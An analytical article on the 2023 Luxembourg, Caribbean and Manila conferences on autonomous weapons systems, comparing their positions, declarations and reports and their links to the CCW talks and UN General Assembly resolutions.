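# The Luxembourg, Caribbean and Indo-Pacific conferences on autonomous weapons and the UN General Assembly resolutions

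## Why states met outside Geneva, and the Luxembourg conference of April 2023

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever its software classifies as a tank would count, but not if an operator picked the tank. States have argued since 2014, mainly at talks in Geneva, about whether such weapons need their own treaty. In 2023 Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago and the Philippines each hosted a conference on the subject outside Geneva, and the UN General Assembly has since named all three conferences in its resolutions.

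The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. Its parties have assigned autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the most recent example, from November 2026. A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia objected to the word "negotiate". The majority made repeated concessions through the last night. By half past three in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the parties still hadn't settled whether the eventual instrument would be binding. Løvold works for Lex International,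 which wants a treaty, but ABC News reported much the same outcome.

Consensus has value because rules that the major military powers have accepted are likely to matter more than rules they have ignored. Ebo (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, treats the problem as balancing progress against the legitimacy that consensus gives.

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, strikes that balance differently. Every UN member sits on it, and it can decide by majority, so no state has a veto. On 1 November 2023, it took 21 separate votes on eight drafts about conventional weapons and forwarded all eight to the full Assembly, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The resulting resolutions are not binding, but they can still open the way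 to a treaty. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch pointed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states reached through the General Assembly, and to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which they negotiated outside the UN.

Many treaty proposals follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach: prohibit some AWS and regulate the rest. They differ over which systems to prohibit. Many states would prohibit only systems that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in armed conflict. That prohibition alone would change little, because using such a weapon would already be illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead wants bans on weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and on weapons that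 directly target people. One of its officials stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that it does not seek a ban on every autonomous weapon.

### From New York to San José

Austria delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states on 21 October 2022. The signatories, who included the United States and the United Kingdom, noted convergence on the two-tier approach in its milder form. They also urged all UN members, not only the parties to the CCW, to give the issue more attention. Such a broad group could sign because the drafters had avoided the hard question of whether the outcome must be binding, as the campaign group Article 36 observed in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*. Luxembourg, the Philippines and the Bahamas signed, but Trinidad and Tobago and the other members of the Caribbean Community did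 not.

The CCW parties met in Geneva the next month. *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (Acheson, 2022) argues that Russia alone overrode the priorities of the vast majority.

Two meetings in February 2023 showed what states could get done outside Geneva. One was a summit on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted in The Hague on 15 and 16 February for some 2,000 delegates (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). At the summit, 57 states agreed to a call to action on responsible use but did not ask for new law. According to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), these states included every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

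At a meeting in San José, Costa Rica, on 23 and 24 February, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) credits Costa Rica's decision to convene its region outside the CCW. According to the Just Security article, Russia and the United States attended only as observers, and that probably helped as much. The San José text was demanding, but it lacked the support of the major powers, most of which had backed a modest text in The Hague.

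### The conference in Luxembourg

Luxembourg's conference, on 25 and 26 April 2023, was a public event rather than a summit of governments or a meeting of a regional bloc. The Luxembourg Directorate of Defence's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference* advertised a free "international public conference" at the Maison des arts et des étudiants in Esch-sur-Alzette. Its stated aims were to raise public awareness and to give governments, industry, academics and campaigners a place to discuss the risks. Anyone attending could question the speakers.

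Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence called the conference expecting it to provide ideas for a national position on lethal autonomous weapons. On 22 July 2022 the cabinet had set up an interministerial working group on these weapons and put the Directorate in charge of coordinating it. The group had to develop the national position, propose rules at the international and, if necessary, the national level, and work out how to verify compliance.

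François Bausch, the defence minister, also argued on security grounds for a national framework against misuse. "States and terrorists alike can make use of this technology," he said in EU Reporter's *Autonomous Weapons Systems to be addressed for the first time in Luxembourg*. The University of Luxembourg's *Meeting with F. Bausch* records that he also spoke with critics of the weapons, namely the AI researcher Toby Walsh and representatives of the campaign against killer robots.

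About 200 people attended each day and 422 followed the livestream, according to *Systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (SALA)* (2023), the Luxembourg government's slides for a later press conference. The programme had one keynote and five panels with 26 experts. Alongside the programme, delegations to the GGE held several meetings of their own, the organisers consulted ten non-governmental organisations, and Bausch met the president of the ICRC.

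Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gave the keynote. *Report on the Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Campani, 2023) gives the fullest account of the keynote and the panels. Scharre began with the difficulty of distinguishing civilians from fighters. A soldier who is unsure about someone can respond in many ways, whereas an autonomous weapon can only attack or hold off. Scharre then said that regulation would work only if its limits were clear, states could respect them during a war, and others could check that they did. Reciprocity also matters, because a state that fears retaliation in kind has a reason to hold back.

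These conditions are hard to meet, and the third may be the hardest. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval.

The panels covered politics, military use, regulation, technology and ethics, and the speakers disagreed on how far the rules should go. Those on regulation all saw a legally binding instrument as the goal and wanted states to start negotiating before they had every answer. Those on military use also wanted red lines, a shared vocabulary and common rules for certification, but none mentioned a binding treaty. They said the technology attracts armies because it multiplies the force of a small army, suits rich countries with few recruits, and no one wants to fall behind. Some thought domestic research was itself a way to counter what rivals were developing.

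A speaker on the ethics panel drew the opposite lesson from the same fear, arguing that the countries most worried about their rivals' autonomous weapons were driving the race when they could have been pressing for rules. Both sides were describing a security dilemma, in which each state arms because it expects the others to. If that description is right, a state that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and a treaty helps only if states can check each other's compliance, which is the subject of Scharre's third condition.

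The military panel also distinguished automated systems, which follow preprogrammed rules, from autonomous ones, which learn from their surroundings and may therefore do unexpected things. Campani objects that this misses the important point, since whoever deploys an automated system may not know where, when or whom it will strike either. The objection seems right, because a weapon is autonomous in the sense that concerns most diplomats when no person picks the particular target, and this can be true of a weapon that runs a fairly simple program.

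Nearly everyone invoked "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep enough understanding of and influence over each use of force. The regulation panel said this meant that the operator can predict the effects of an attack, understands what is going to happen and can explain what the system is doing. The military panel called it key but didn't define it. This suggests that participants agreed more on the phrase than on its meaning. Christian Guillermet-Fernández, the Costa Rican vice-minister who had helped bring about the Belén Communiqué, told the conference that a treaty would require a strong consensus on human control, according to Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023* (2023).

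Speakers on both the regulation and the ethics panels proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ethical argument was that these weapons violate human dignity, because a system that identifies a person as a pattern in its data cannot understand what it is about to destroy, and the victim cannot learn why they were targeted. One speaker argued that a weapon may comply with IHL and still not be good enough. Others were less sure that autonomy is the problem. One replied that machines are not moral agents, but people can still use them in line with certain values. Participants also examined the claim that such systems might protect civilians better than soldiers do, which the 70 states had accepted as possible for new technologies in certain circumstances.

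The technical panel asked how an engineer can turn a legal rule into a testable requirement. By Campani's account, it did not find an answer, but it explained why testing has to begin early. A weapon that communicates little in operation gives an attacker few ways in, so a competent attacker would plant malicious code during development, perhaps through open-source components. Because the weapon communicates so little, people are also less likely to notice the code once it is running. The panel therefore wanted checks throughout the software's life, including on the data that goes into it, and limits on how far a system may adapt after testing.

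### The ICRC president's case for binding rules

On the second day, Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, made the most developed argument for a treaty. Spoljaric (2023) started from the duty that IHL already places on those who plan and decide on an attack to anticipate and limit its effects. Someone who does not know what a weapon will strike, or when, will struggle to do either.

Spoljaric illustrated this with loitering weapons and anti-personnel landmines. A loitering weapon is a cross between a missile and a drone that waits above an area before it strikes. As far as the ICRC knows, operators still choose the targets of most loitering weapons, but some militaries and manufacturers have signalled that they intend to let these weapons strike autonomously, which may require only "a software update or a change in doctrine". States banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Whoever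 lays a mine does not choose whom it will hit or when, and Spoljaric added that the user of a mobile autonomous weapon may not even know where it will strike.

The landmine comparison is good but limited. Spoljaric's point was about who chooses the target. A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that a mine reacts to pressure and cannot tell a soldier from a child, while a sensor with good software might. Better sensors reduce mistakes, but a human still doesn't choose the target. The two sides disagree about how much that matters if the machine really did make fewer mistakes.

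Spoljaric agreed that IHL already applies to these weapons, but not that this makes new law unnecessary. She argued that states read the existing rules differently and so disagree about which limits follow from them. She said new law would settle those differences and respond to ethical concerns. This argument is stronger than claiming that the law has a gap, because a state can believe that IHL is complete and still admit that governments disagree about what it requires. But it gives no reason to expect a state that benefits from the ambiguity to give it up. Spoljaric called for political leadership and urged other European states in particular to follow Luxembourg.

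The conference appears to have issued no declaration or communiqué. The Luxembourg government listed the speakers, the side meetings and the launch of a public survey among its results, but no agreed document. Article 36, which follows these meetings closely, reported none either. It judged the event "less ambitious" than Costa Rica's, but still a sign of growing appetite for work outside the CCW. The General Assembly still named the conference in its later resolutions.

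### What Luxembourg decided afterwards

Bausch presented the working group's results on 11 September 2023. The group had consulted 30 national and international experts, and the cabinet had approved its definition of an AWS. Chronicle.lu (2023) gives an English version of the definition, which covers any weapon system that can identify, select and use force against a target "without human intervention".

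The group left the word "lethal" out of its definition. The Directorate of Defence explained that such weapons can also serve non-lethal purposes and that diplomats no longer used the qualifier. The first reason is sound, but the second was premature, since the resolution that the First Committee approved seven weeks later was about "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The definition also lacks a phrase such as "once activated". Because somebody switches on every weapon, a government could try to escape the definition by arguing that none of its weapons acts without human intervention.

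Luxembourg adopted the two-tier approach. It would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and regulate all others under the principles of appropriate human control and human responsibility. The position's wording thus divides weapons by whether they can comply with the law, although Chronicle.lu describes the division as one between fully and partly autonomous weapons.

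This is the milder version of the first tier, and it is close to what Luxembourg had already signed in October 2022, which also uses the word "appropriate". The conference does not appear to have changed the government's views. The position it presented includes neither the ban on weapons that target people, which speakers on two panels had proposed, nor the legally binding instrument that Spoljaric had demanded.

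Its influence is easier to see in the national action plan, which has eight recommendations and eleven follow-up actions. Three recommendations are diplomatic: promote the position abroad, take part in international talks, and reaffirm the eleven guiding principles that the CCW parties endorsed in 2019. The others concern Luxembourg itself, and several match concerns raised in the technical and ethics panels. The government would look for ways to control civilian technology that could end up in an autonomous weapon, and would alert research institutes to that risk. It would identify recognised standards for assessing such systems and fund research on the underlying technologies. The army would study how to require a risk assessment for new weapons that use emerging technology, and whether to write human responsibility into its doctrine or an ethical charter. Work would also continue on a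 permanent state ethics committee that includes AI experts.

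## The Caribbean conference and its declaration, September 2023

Luxembourg, a party to the CCW, held its conference to help settle its national position. Most of the 15 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) did not belong to the treaty, and their discussion started from that problem.

Attorneys general and other officials from the region met in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 11 and 12 July 2023 for what was formally a workshop on getting more states to join the CCW. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and IMPACS, CARICOM's agency for crime and security, sponsored it, according to Stabroek News' *Trinidad AG takes recommendations on 'killer robots' to Cabinet* (2023). Michael Jones, the executive director of IMPACS, told the delegates that only four Caribbean states were parties to the CCW. Just one of those four and one Caribbean observer had apparently attended the talks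 on autonomous weapons since they began in 2014. "Our voices are not heard," Jones said, according to the Jamaica Observer (2023).

Reginald Armour, Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, told reporters that if a child runs in front of a weapon controlled by an algorithm, no human is there to stop it, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Caricom to discuss risks of lethal autonomous weapons*. He also reminded delegates that CARICOM's members have long taken joint positions on disarmament treaties.

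The workshop ended with a plan to develop a common position and a recommendation that the heads of government adopt a declaration. Eight weeks later, delegates to a conference, rather than the heads of government, adopted a declaration for the region.

### The conference in Port of Spain

The conference took place on 5 and 6 September 2023. Two official bodies, IMPACS and the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, organised it with Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that works for peace, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups campaigning for a treaty. CARICOM's list of participants included government delegates, diplomats from the region's UN missions, the Caribbean Court of Justice, the regional public health agency and the Regional Security System. Observer countries and the ICRC also sent officials.

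Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, had helped present the Belén Communiqué in February. At the opening, she joined Armour, Michael Jones and Fitzgerald Hinds, the host country's security minister, in calling for a new binding treaty. The hosts' reasons mostly concerned security at home. TTT's *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region* reports that Jones expected the weapons to change how the region polices communities and secures borders, while Hinds worried about them falling into the wrong hands.

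Richards (2023), in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"*, quotes Trinidad and Tobago repeating its support for binding rules and Belize urging its neighbours towards negotiations on a prohibition. Barbados was more cautious, acknowledging that autonomous weapons could bring a significant military advantage but weighing this against the loss of human control over critical decisions.

Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, gave the most alarming address. In the shortened version, *Caribbean, let's ban lethal autonomous weapons* (Sanders, 2023), he asked readers to imagine a drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill a particular person. A drug gang could send it after a judge, a police officer or a politician. Caribbean states struggle to patrol their long sea borders, and they could not afford the new counter-terrorism units and intelligence networks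 needed to counter such a threat. Sanders therefore wanted the region to act without waiting for a treaty. He wanted its governments to ban imports of autonomous weapons, punish anyone who breaches the ban, and set still heavier penalties for using one. He also wanted every Caribbean leader to call for a treaty at the General Assembly.

Sanders pointed to Ukraine to show what such machines can do, but gave no example of criminals using an autonomous weapon. An import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a commercial drone may become an autonomous weapon only after it clears customs, when someone adds explosives and downloaded software. The proposal might still be worth having, since it would let the police charge someone before an attack, but it would do less to keep the weapons out than Sanders suggested.

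The ICRC's regional director, Sophie Orr, was more concerned with armed conflict. In *Regulating autonomous weapons*, Orr (2023) repeated the ICRC's call for bans on unpredictable systems and on systems that target people. She proposed strict limits on all other autonomous weapons. Armed forces would use them only against clearly military objects, such as tanks or missiles, and only where there are no civilians. The rules would also limit the area, duration and scale of an attack, and require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

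Orr defended the ban on targeting people with a legal argument as well as an ethical one. In Orr's view, it is hard to think of a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking IHL. This is plausible because a tank is a military object whoever is inside it, whereas a person may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The law protects all of these people, and recognising them often requires interpreting their behaviour. But a significant risk does not make a violation certain, so a state that trusts its software could accept Orr's premise and still ask for strict limits instead of a ban.

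### What the states agreed

The states adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems on the second day. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes its central commitment, to work together towards negotiating a binding treaty. The Port of Spain text is more specific than the February communiqué, which called for "prohibitions and regulations" without settling which systems to prohibit.

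The treaty would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable AWS capable of using force without meaningful human control". This resembles Orr's ban on unpredictable systems. Read strictly, however, it covers only weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable *and* able to use force without meaningful human control, so it might not cover a highly predictable weapon that no one supervises. The drafters may have thought that unpredictability and lack of control always go together. They often do, but a state looking for an exception could use the gap.

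It would also prohibit systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The word "employed" covers cases that a ban on design alone would miss, such as when a manufacturer sells a system for destroying vehicles and an army aims it at people on foot.

These prohibitions go further than Luxembourg's position, announced five days later, which would ban only weapons that cannot comply with international law. The declaration's third element, "regulations for other forms of AWS", is much vaguer. It includes no list of limits like Orr's, so the states had agreed to regulate most autonomous weapons without agreeing how.

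On where to negotiate, the declaration encourages work in "the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums". This suits the region because fourteen of CARICOM's members sit in the General Assembly and only a few belong to the CCW. Joining the CCW would give a Caribbean state a seat and a veto, but these states wanted an agreement and had little use for the power to block one. Trinidad and Tobago had already welcomed, at the San José meeting, the idea of action in the General Assembly, according to Just Security.

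In some less quoted clauses, the states promised to keep a unified stance wherever the subject arose and to work with IMPACS to promote it. They also asked international organisations, companies, universities and others for money, technical help and training so that they could take part in negotiations "meaningfully". This request responds directly to the attendance record that Jones had described in July.

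Sources differ on how strongly the states called for a treaty. In CARICOM's press release, they call for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument, which the headline changes to "urgent negotiation". Stop Killer Robots and Richards both quote a resolution to "encourage the pursuit" of one, without "urgent". The two phrases may come from different parts of the declaration. If only one is right, the milder version looks more reliable, because Stop Killer Robots quotes it within a longer passage and, as a campaign that wants urgent negotiations, had no reason to leave the word out. Richards's article is weaker confirmation than a second newspaper would normally be, because it came out of a joint media project with Soka Gakkai International.

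The number of endorsing states is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives 15, while CARICOM's press release refers only to "CARICOM states", without a number. When Jamaica presented the declaration at the UN a month later, it spoke on behalf of 14 states. Human Rights Watch most likely counted every member of CARICOM, including Montserrat, a British territory with no UN seat. The difference matters little politically, but 14 is the better figure for counting governments that can vote in the General Assembly.

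### Gangs, policing and discrimination

CARICOM thought its main contribution was to draw attention to security inside countries. It argued that discussions of autonomous weapons had concentrated on war and IHL and had neglected this subject. In the declaration, it therefore calls for a treaty that takes account of "the risks of diversion to non-state actors", meaning that weapons made for one user end up with another, such as a gang or a terrorist group. It also mentions law enforcement and border security.

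The region's experience with guns explains much of this. In April 2023 its heads of government had met in Port of Spain and declared a "War on Guns". SKNIS's *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns* (2023) records their "grave concern" at illegal gun exports from the United States. CARICOM's members do not manufacture or export conventional weapons and import few of them, yet they spend scarce development money dealing with the consequences of the illegal trade. They had good reason to expect that autonomous weapons, also invented elsewhere, might reach them through illegal trade too.

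This concern also affects what a useful treaty would contain. Gangs that commit murder are already breaking the law, so a rule against using autonomous weapons would add little. Rules on who may make these weapons, who may buy them and how armies must store them could do more. A treaty that covered only how to attack lawfully in war would leave most of the Caribbean problem unaddressed.

The reference to policing is harder to interpret. A police operation against a gang usually falls outside IHL and under human rights law, which permits lethal force in far fewer situations. A treaty that covered policing could therefore limit what governments do to their own citizens. But the clause refers to the "challenges" that autonomous weapons pose to law enforcement and border security, which seems to express concern about well-armed smugglers rather than commit Caribbean police not to use such weapons.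 The ban on systems used against persons would probably cover the police anyway, if it was meant to apply outside war.

The declaration also asks states to address discrimination based on race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion, gender, age or other status. A weapon that identifies people from sensor data can make more mistakes about some groups than others, depending on the data that engineers used to build it. The states mention discrimination alongside "digital dehumanisation", the idea that a machine reduces a person to data before deciding whether to use force. Better data might make the mistakes less common, but the weapon would still reduce people to data, so the concern about dehumanisation supports a ban on targeting people however accurate the software becomes.

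### Whose position the declaration states

Campaigners very likely influenced the declaration's wording. Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, which already wanted a treaty, helped to run the meeting. On the first day, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT leads way on draft policy against AI weaponry* named Soka Gakkai International as a partner of the attorney general's office and IMPACS in proposing a "zero-draft policy", or first draft, to the international community. On the second day, Hayley Ramsay-Jones, one of Soka Gakkai International's directors, spoke in a session on "intersectional perspectives", according to the organisation's *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons*. The declaration asks for "an intersectional approach" to discrimination, and "digital dehumanisation" is a phrase the campaign often uses.

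The declaration can still express the Caribbean governments' own views even though others helped to draft it. The July workshop had recommended a declaration before the September conference, and Stop Killer Robots attended that workshop but was not among its reported sponsors. The material on gangs and diversion is consistent with what IMPACS had been saying independently. Governments with few disarmament specialists also have good reasons to accept help from people who work on the subject full time.

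The region's governments may not be equally committed to every clause of the declaration, though. The parts they repeated in later statements are some evidence of what they cared about.

### What CARICOM told the First Committee

Brian Wallace, Jamaica's ambassador to the UN, spoke for CARICOM's 14 UN members on 2 October 2023, less than a month after the conference. In *First Committee General Debate* (Wallace, 2023), he announced that the members had adopted the declaration and were joining the effort to negotiate a binding treaty. He acknowledged the CCW's work but asked for a broader and more inclusive discussion. He also repeated the warning about criminal groups, gangs and terrorists, in wording very close to Michael Jones's in July.

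Wallace said the treaty would prohibit "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems, but did not mention discrimination, policing, border security or the ban on systems used against people. The statement also repeated the list of "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical" concerns from the joint statement of October 2022, which most CARICOM members had not signed.

One omission is weak evidence, since Wallace had to cover everything from ammunition to nuclear weapons and also spoke more generally of a treaty with "prohibitions and regulations". But Wallace had room to name one prohibition, and chose the one that other governments find easier to accept. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) gives some idea of the difference. The group, which is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, looked at 58 submissions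 that states and groups of states sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. Of these, 35 clearly supported negotiating a treaty, but only 12 mentioned a need to ban systems that target people.

CARICOM's declaration was one of the 58, but it probably arrived late. The Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024), reproduces the views received by 25 May 2024 and leaves later ones to a website. Its annexes contain no reply from CARICOM or any of its members. This absence suggests that the region, which had complained of going unheard, was serious when it asked for help with diplomacy.

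In CARICOM's *General Debate of the First Committee* of October 2025, the 14 states still "strongly" supported a binding treaty and recalled their declaration, though they added the word "Lethal" to its title. They summarised the declaration as a demand that the weapons stay under meaningful human control and comply fully with IHL, and left out both of its prohibitions. This summary is compatible with the declaration, but a government that rejected both prohibitions could also agree with it.

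The passage on autonomous weapons also no longer mentioned gangs, although the same statement named gang violence among the harms that small arms cause in the region. The passage described the Caribbean as "far from the battlefields where such systems may first be deployed" and said its interest lay in preserving the international rules on which small states depend. Two years earlier, Sanders had told the conference that the danger to the region was immediate.

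## The Manila meeting of Indo-Pacific states, December 2023

In December 2023, three months after CARICOM's members agreed on a common text in Port of Spain, the Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific states in Manila. The region was larger and more divided than the Caribbean, and the Philippines did not try to produce a common text.

The Philippines already wanted a treaty before it hosted the Manila meeting. In July 2022 it and nine other states, of which only Kazakhstan was also Asian, submitted a draft to the GGE, according to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva. That September, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called at the General Assembly for ways to prevent the weaponisation of emerging technologies. A year later, Foreign Secretary Enrique Manalo asked the Assembly for negotiations on legally binding rules for lethal autonomous weapons. BusinessMirror reported that the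 Philippines would host its Indo-Pacific partners in December "to craft" such rules.

The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs announced a meeting to consider autonomous weapons from the Indo-Pacific's point of view, and promised only a summary report of what the states said. It noted that Costa Rica and Luxembourg had already held conferences and argued that the global debate should include other regions. In the department's *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023), Foreign Affairs Secretary Manalo complained that the region's "diverse and crucial voices" were missing.

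Michael Jones had said much the same about the Caribbean, where it was clearly true. It is less true of the Indo-Pacific as a whole, since China, India, Japan, Australia and South Korea all take part in the Geneva talks. The states missing from the talks were mostly Pacific islands and smaller Asian countries.

The meeting took place six weeks after the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons, too late to influence that vote. The resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and Manalo hoped the meeting would help each state prepare its reply. The Philippines also had a national interest in hosting well, because it was seeking a Security Council seat for 2027 and 2028. In the same speech, Manalo asked every country present to support its bid.

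### Two days in Makati

The meeting took place on 13 and 14 December 2023 in Makati, a city in Metro Manila. On the first day, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs put attendance at more than 30 countries. Its closing statement, *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023), gives 24 Indo-Pacific states and five observers, 29 in total. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because the higher one is close to the 32 states the department had expected beforehand. Sixteen civil society organisations and pupils from two science high schools also attended.

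The ministry organised the meeting with the defence department and Nonviolence International Southeast Asia, a campaign group that had worked with the government for years. In February 2020 the group and the Philippine envoy on transnational crime had organised the country's first national meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the group's primer for Philippine policymakers. In July 2021 the group and the Philippine mission in Geneva briefed the missions of other Southeast Asian states. The group's *Key Elements of the Treaty Banning Fully Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) acknowledges funding from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

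Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Federico Villegas, who chaired that year's meeting of the CCW parties, opened the event by video. Manalo and Uduch Sengebau Senior, the vice-president of Palau, spoke in person.

Three panels followed. According to the programme, the speakers on the first were the AI researcher Toby Walsh, Peter Kua of the company Quandatics AI and Mitzi Austero of Nonviolence International Southeast Asia, who were to explain the technology and how it might change war. The second panel covered humanitarian law, the ethics of letting an algorithm decide whether someone dies, and the risk of an arms race. Its speakers included former International Criminal Court judge Raul Pangalangan, Shahrukh Khan of Pakistan's foreign ministry, Taniel Yusef of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Bonnie Docherty.

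The third panel compared the possible remedies, from voluntary measures to a treaty. The panelists included the Philippine diplomat Jonelle John Domingo, the legal scholar Rain Liivoja, the ICRC lawyer Georgia Hinds and Tiana Melita Desker of Singapore's defence ministry. They discussed the Philippine-backed draft, which would become the CCW's sixth protocol, as one option among several. If the hosts had wanted the region to endorse the draft, they would more likely have circulated it as the basis for a negotiation.

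Fred Lubang of Nonviolence International Southeast Asia chaired the second day's discussions. The organisers asked participants how the risks appeared in the region, whether any dangers specific to its communities had been overlooked, and which regional bodies might deal with them. The programme closed with a researcher's synthesis and a speech, with no time set aside to adopt a text.

### The sea and other regional concerns

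Sengebau Senior made the most distinctive argument. "Our economies are intricately linked to the well-being of our marine life," she said in RNZ's *Palau makes stand against autonomous weapons revolution* (2023), and called autonomous weapons a danger to that balance. She asked states to assess the risks carefully before adopting them. She also acknowledged that Palau depends on the United States for its defence, and thanked Japan, Australia and Norway for help with maritime security and clearing unexploded ordnance. It is easier for a government in that position to urge caution than to denounce its protectors' weapons programmes.

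In Manila, representatives of Pacific island states responded to the view that autonomous submarine warfare is relatively desirable because there are few civilians underwater. They said that damage to marine ecology directly affects their livelihoods. The Philippines later reported this exchange in its reply to the Secretary-General.

This is a good answer to the claim that such a war would harm hardly anyone. It is less relevant to autonomy, because a torpedo does the same damage to a reef whether a sailor or a computer chose the target. The environmental case for special rules also depends on the assumption that navies would fight underwater more often, or less carefully, if they didn't have to send crews, which may well be true.

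When the Philippines took the meeting's concerns to Geneva in March 2024, the discussion also covered maritime security and the effect of autonomous weapons on weapons of mass destruction. Carlos Sorreta, its ambassador there, described the Indo-Pacific as a "region of high tension" with flashpoints throughout, according to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva (2024). The mission does not explain the link to weapons of mass destruction in its account. One possible link is that autonomous vessels could get better at tracking the submarines that some states rely on for nuclear retaliation, making those states more nervous in a crisis.

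Sorreta was worried about states using force against each other, whereas CARICOM had feared weapons in the hands of gangs. The Philippines mentioned armed groups only briefly in its reply to the Secretary-General.

### A report instead of a declaration

The Philippines wrote the promised report and attached it to that reply on 16 May 2024. The United Nations kept the attachment on file but did not print it with the rest. The report's title, "Philippine Report on the Manila Meeting", presents it as the host's account. The ministry had planned it as a record of the participants' views, with suggestions for continuing the conversation. Such a record commits no one except, at most, the Philippine government.

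Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes the CARICOM text as "a negotiated political declaration" and quotes from it, but mentions the Manila meeting only as one that the campaign's representatives attended.

Manalo had prepared participants for this in his *Welcome Remarks*, saying, "The goal is not to speak in one voice," although he also invited them to develop "common approaches". The obvious explanation is that the Indo-Pacific has no equivalent of CARICOM. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) covers only part of the region and has made little progress on the subject. Jan Michael Gomez, the foreign ministry director who moderated the third panel, said in April 2025 that ASEAN's foreign ministers had included a paragraph on these weapons in their 2023 communiqué, but that its mechanisms remained underdeveloped. His talk appears in UP CIDS's *Diplomacy in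 the Age of Technological Disruption* (2026).

This can't be the whole explanation, because Costa Rica had convened its region itself and still got a communiqué. The more important obstacle was probably that Indo-Pacific governments disagreed about whether there should be a treaty at all. The involvement of campaigners doesn't explain the different outcomes, since they helped to organise both the Port of Spain and Manila meetings.

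### Two drafts in Geneva

In March 2023, Australia, Japan and South Korea had submitted draft articles to the GGE with the United States, Canada, Poland and the United Kingdom. The American delegate said in the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) that the articles clarified how the principles and rules of IHL apply to autonomous weapons. She said it was too early to negotiate a binding instrument and that the United States opposed any parallel process outside the CCW. Manalo told the Manila meeting that the Philippines and 14 other countries had proposed a protocol "outlawing fully autonomous weapon systems".

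South Korea and the Philippines are in different camps, but in their 2024 replies to the Secretary-General, both wanted to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and to continue the work under the CCW. They disagreed about human control. South Korea wrote that "a degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for complying with the law. It would decide case by case whether an attack can distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and include proper precautions. It still wanted armed forces to keep a responsible chain of human command, as a way to reduce risk.

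The Philippines values human control in itself. In its reply, it proposes prohibiting weapons "designed to be used outside the scope of meaningful human control", on grounds of human dignity as well as law. South Korea could therefore accept, with safeguards, a very accurate weapon that nobody supervised, while the Philippines would still want it banned. A declaration in Manila would have had to settle this disagreement or, more likely, use wording vague enough for both sides to accept.

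The meeting doesn't seem to have moved the region towards the Philippine position. In 2024 the Philippines signed a joint reply to the Secretary-General with 13 other states, and again none of them came from East Asia, Southeast Asia or the Pacific. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a 2025 working paper by Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United States and seven other states, and another that Singapore joined. At UN consultations in New York that May, Australia, speaking for 21 states, said that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Acheson, 2025, *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*). South Korea also objected to a parallel process.

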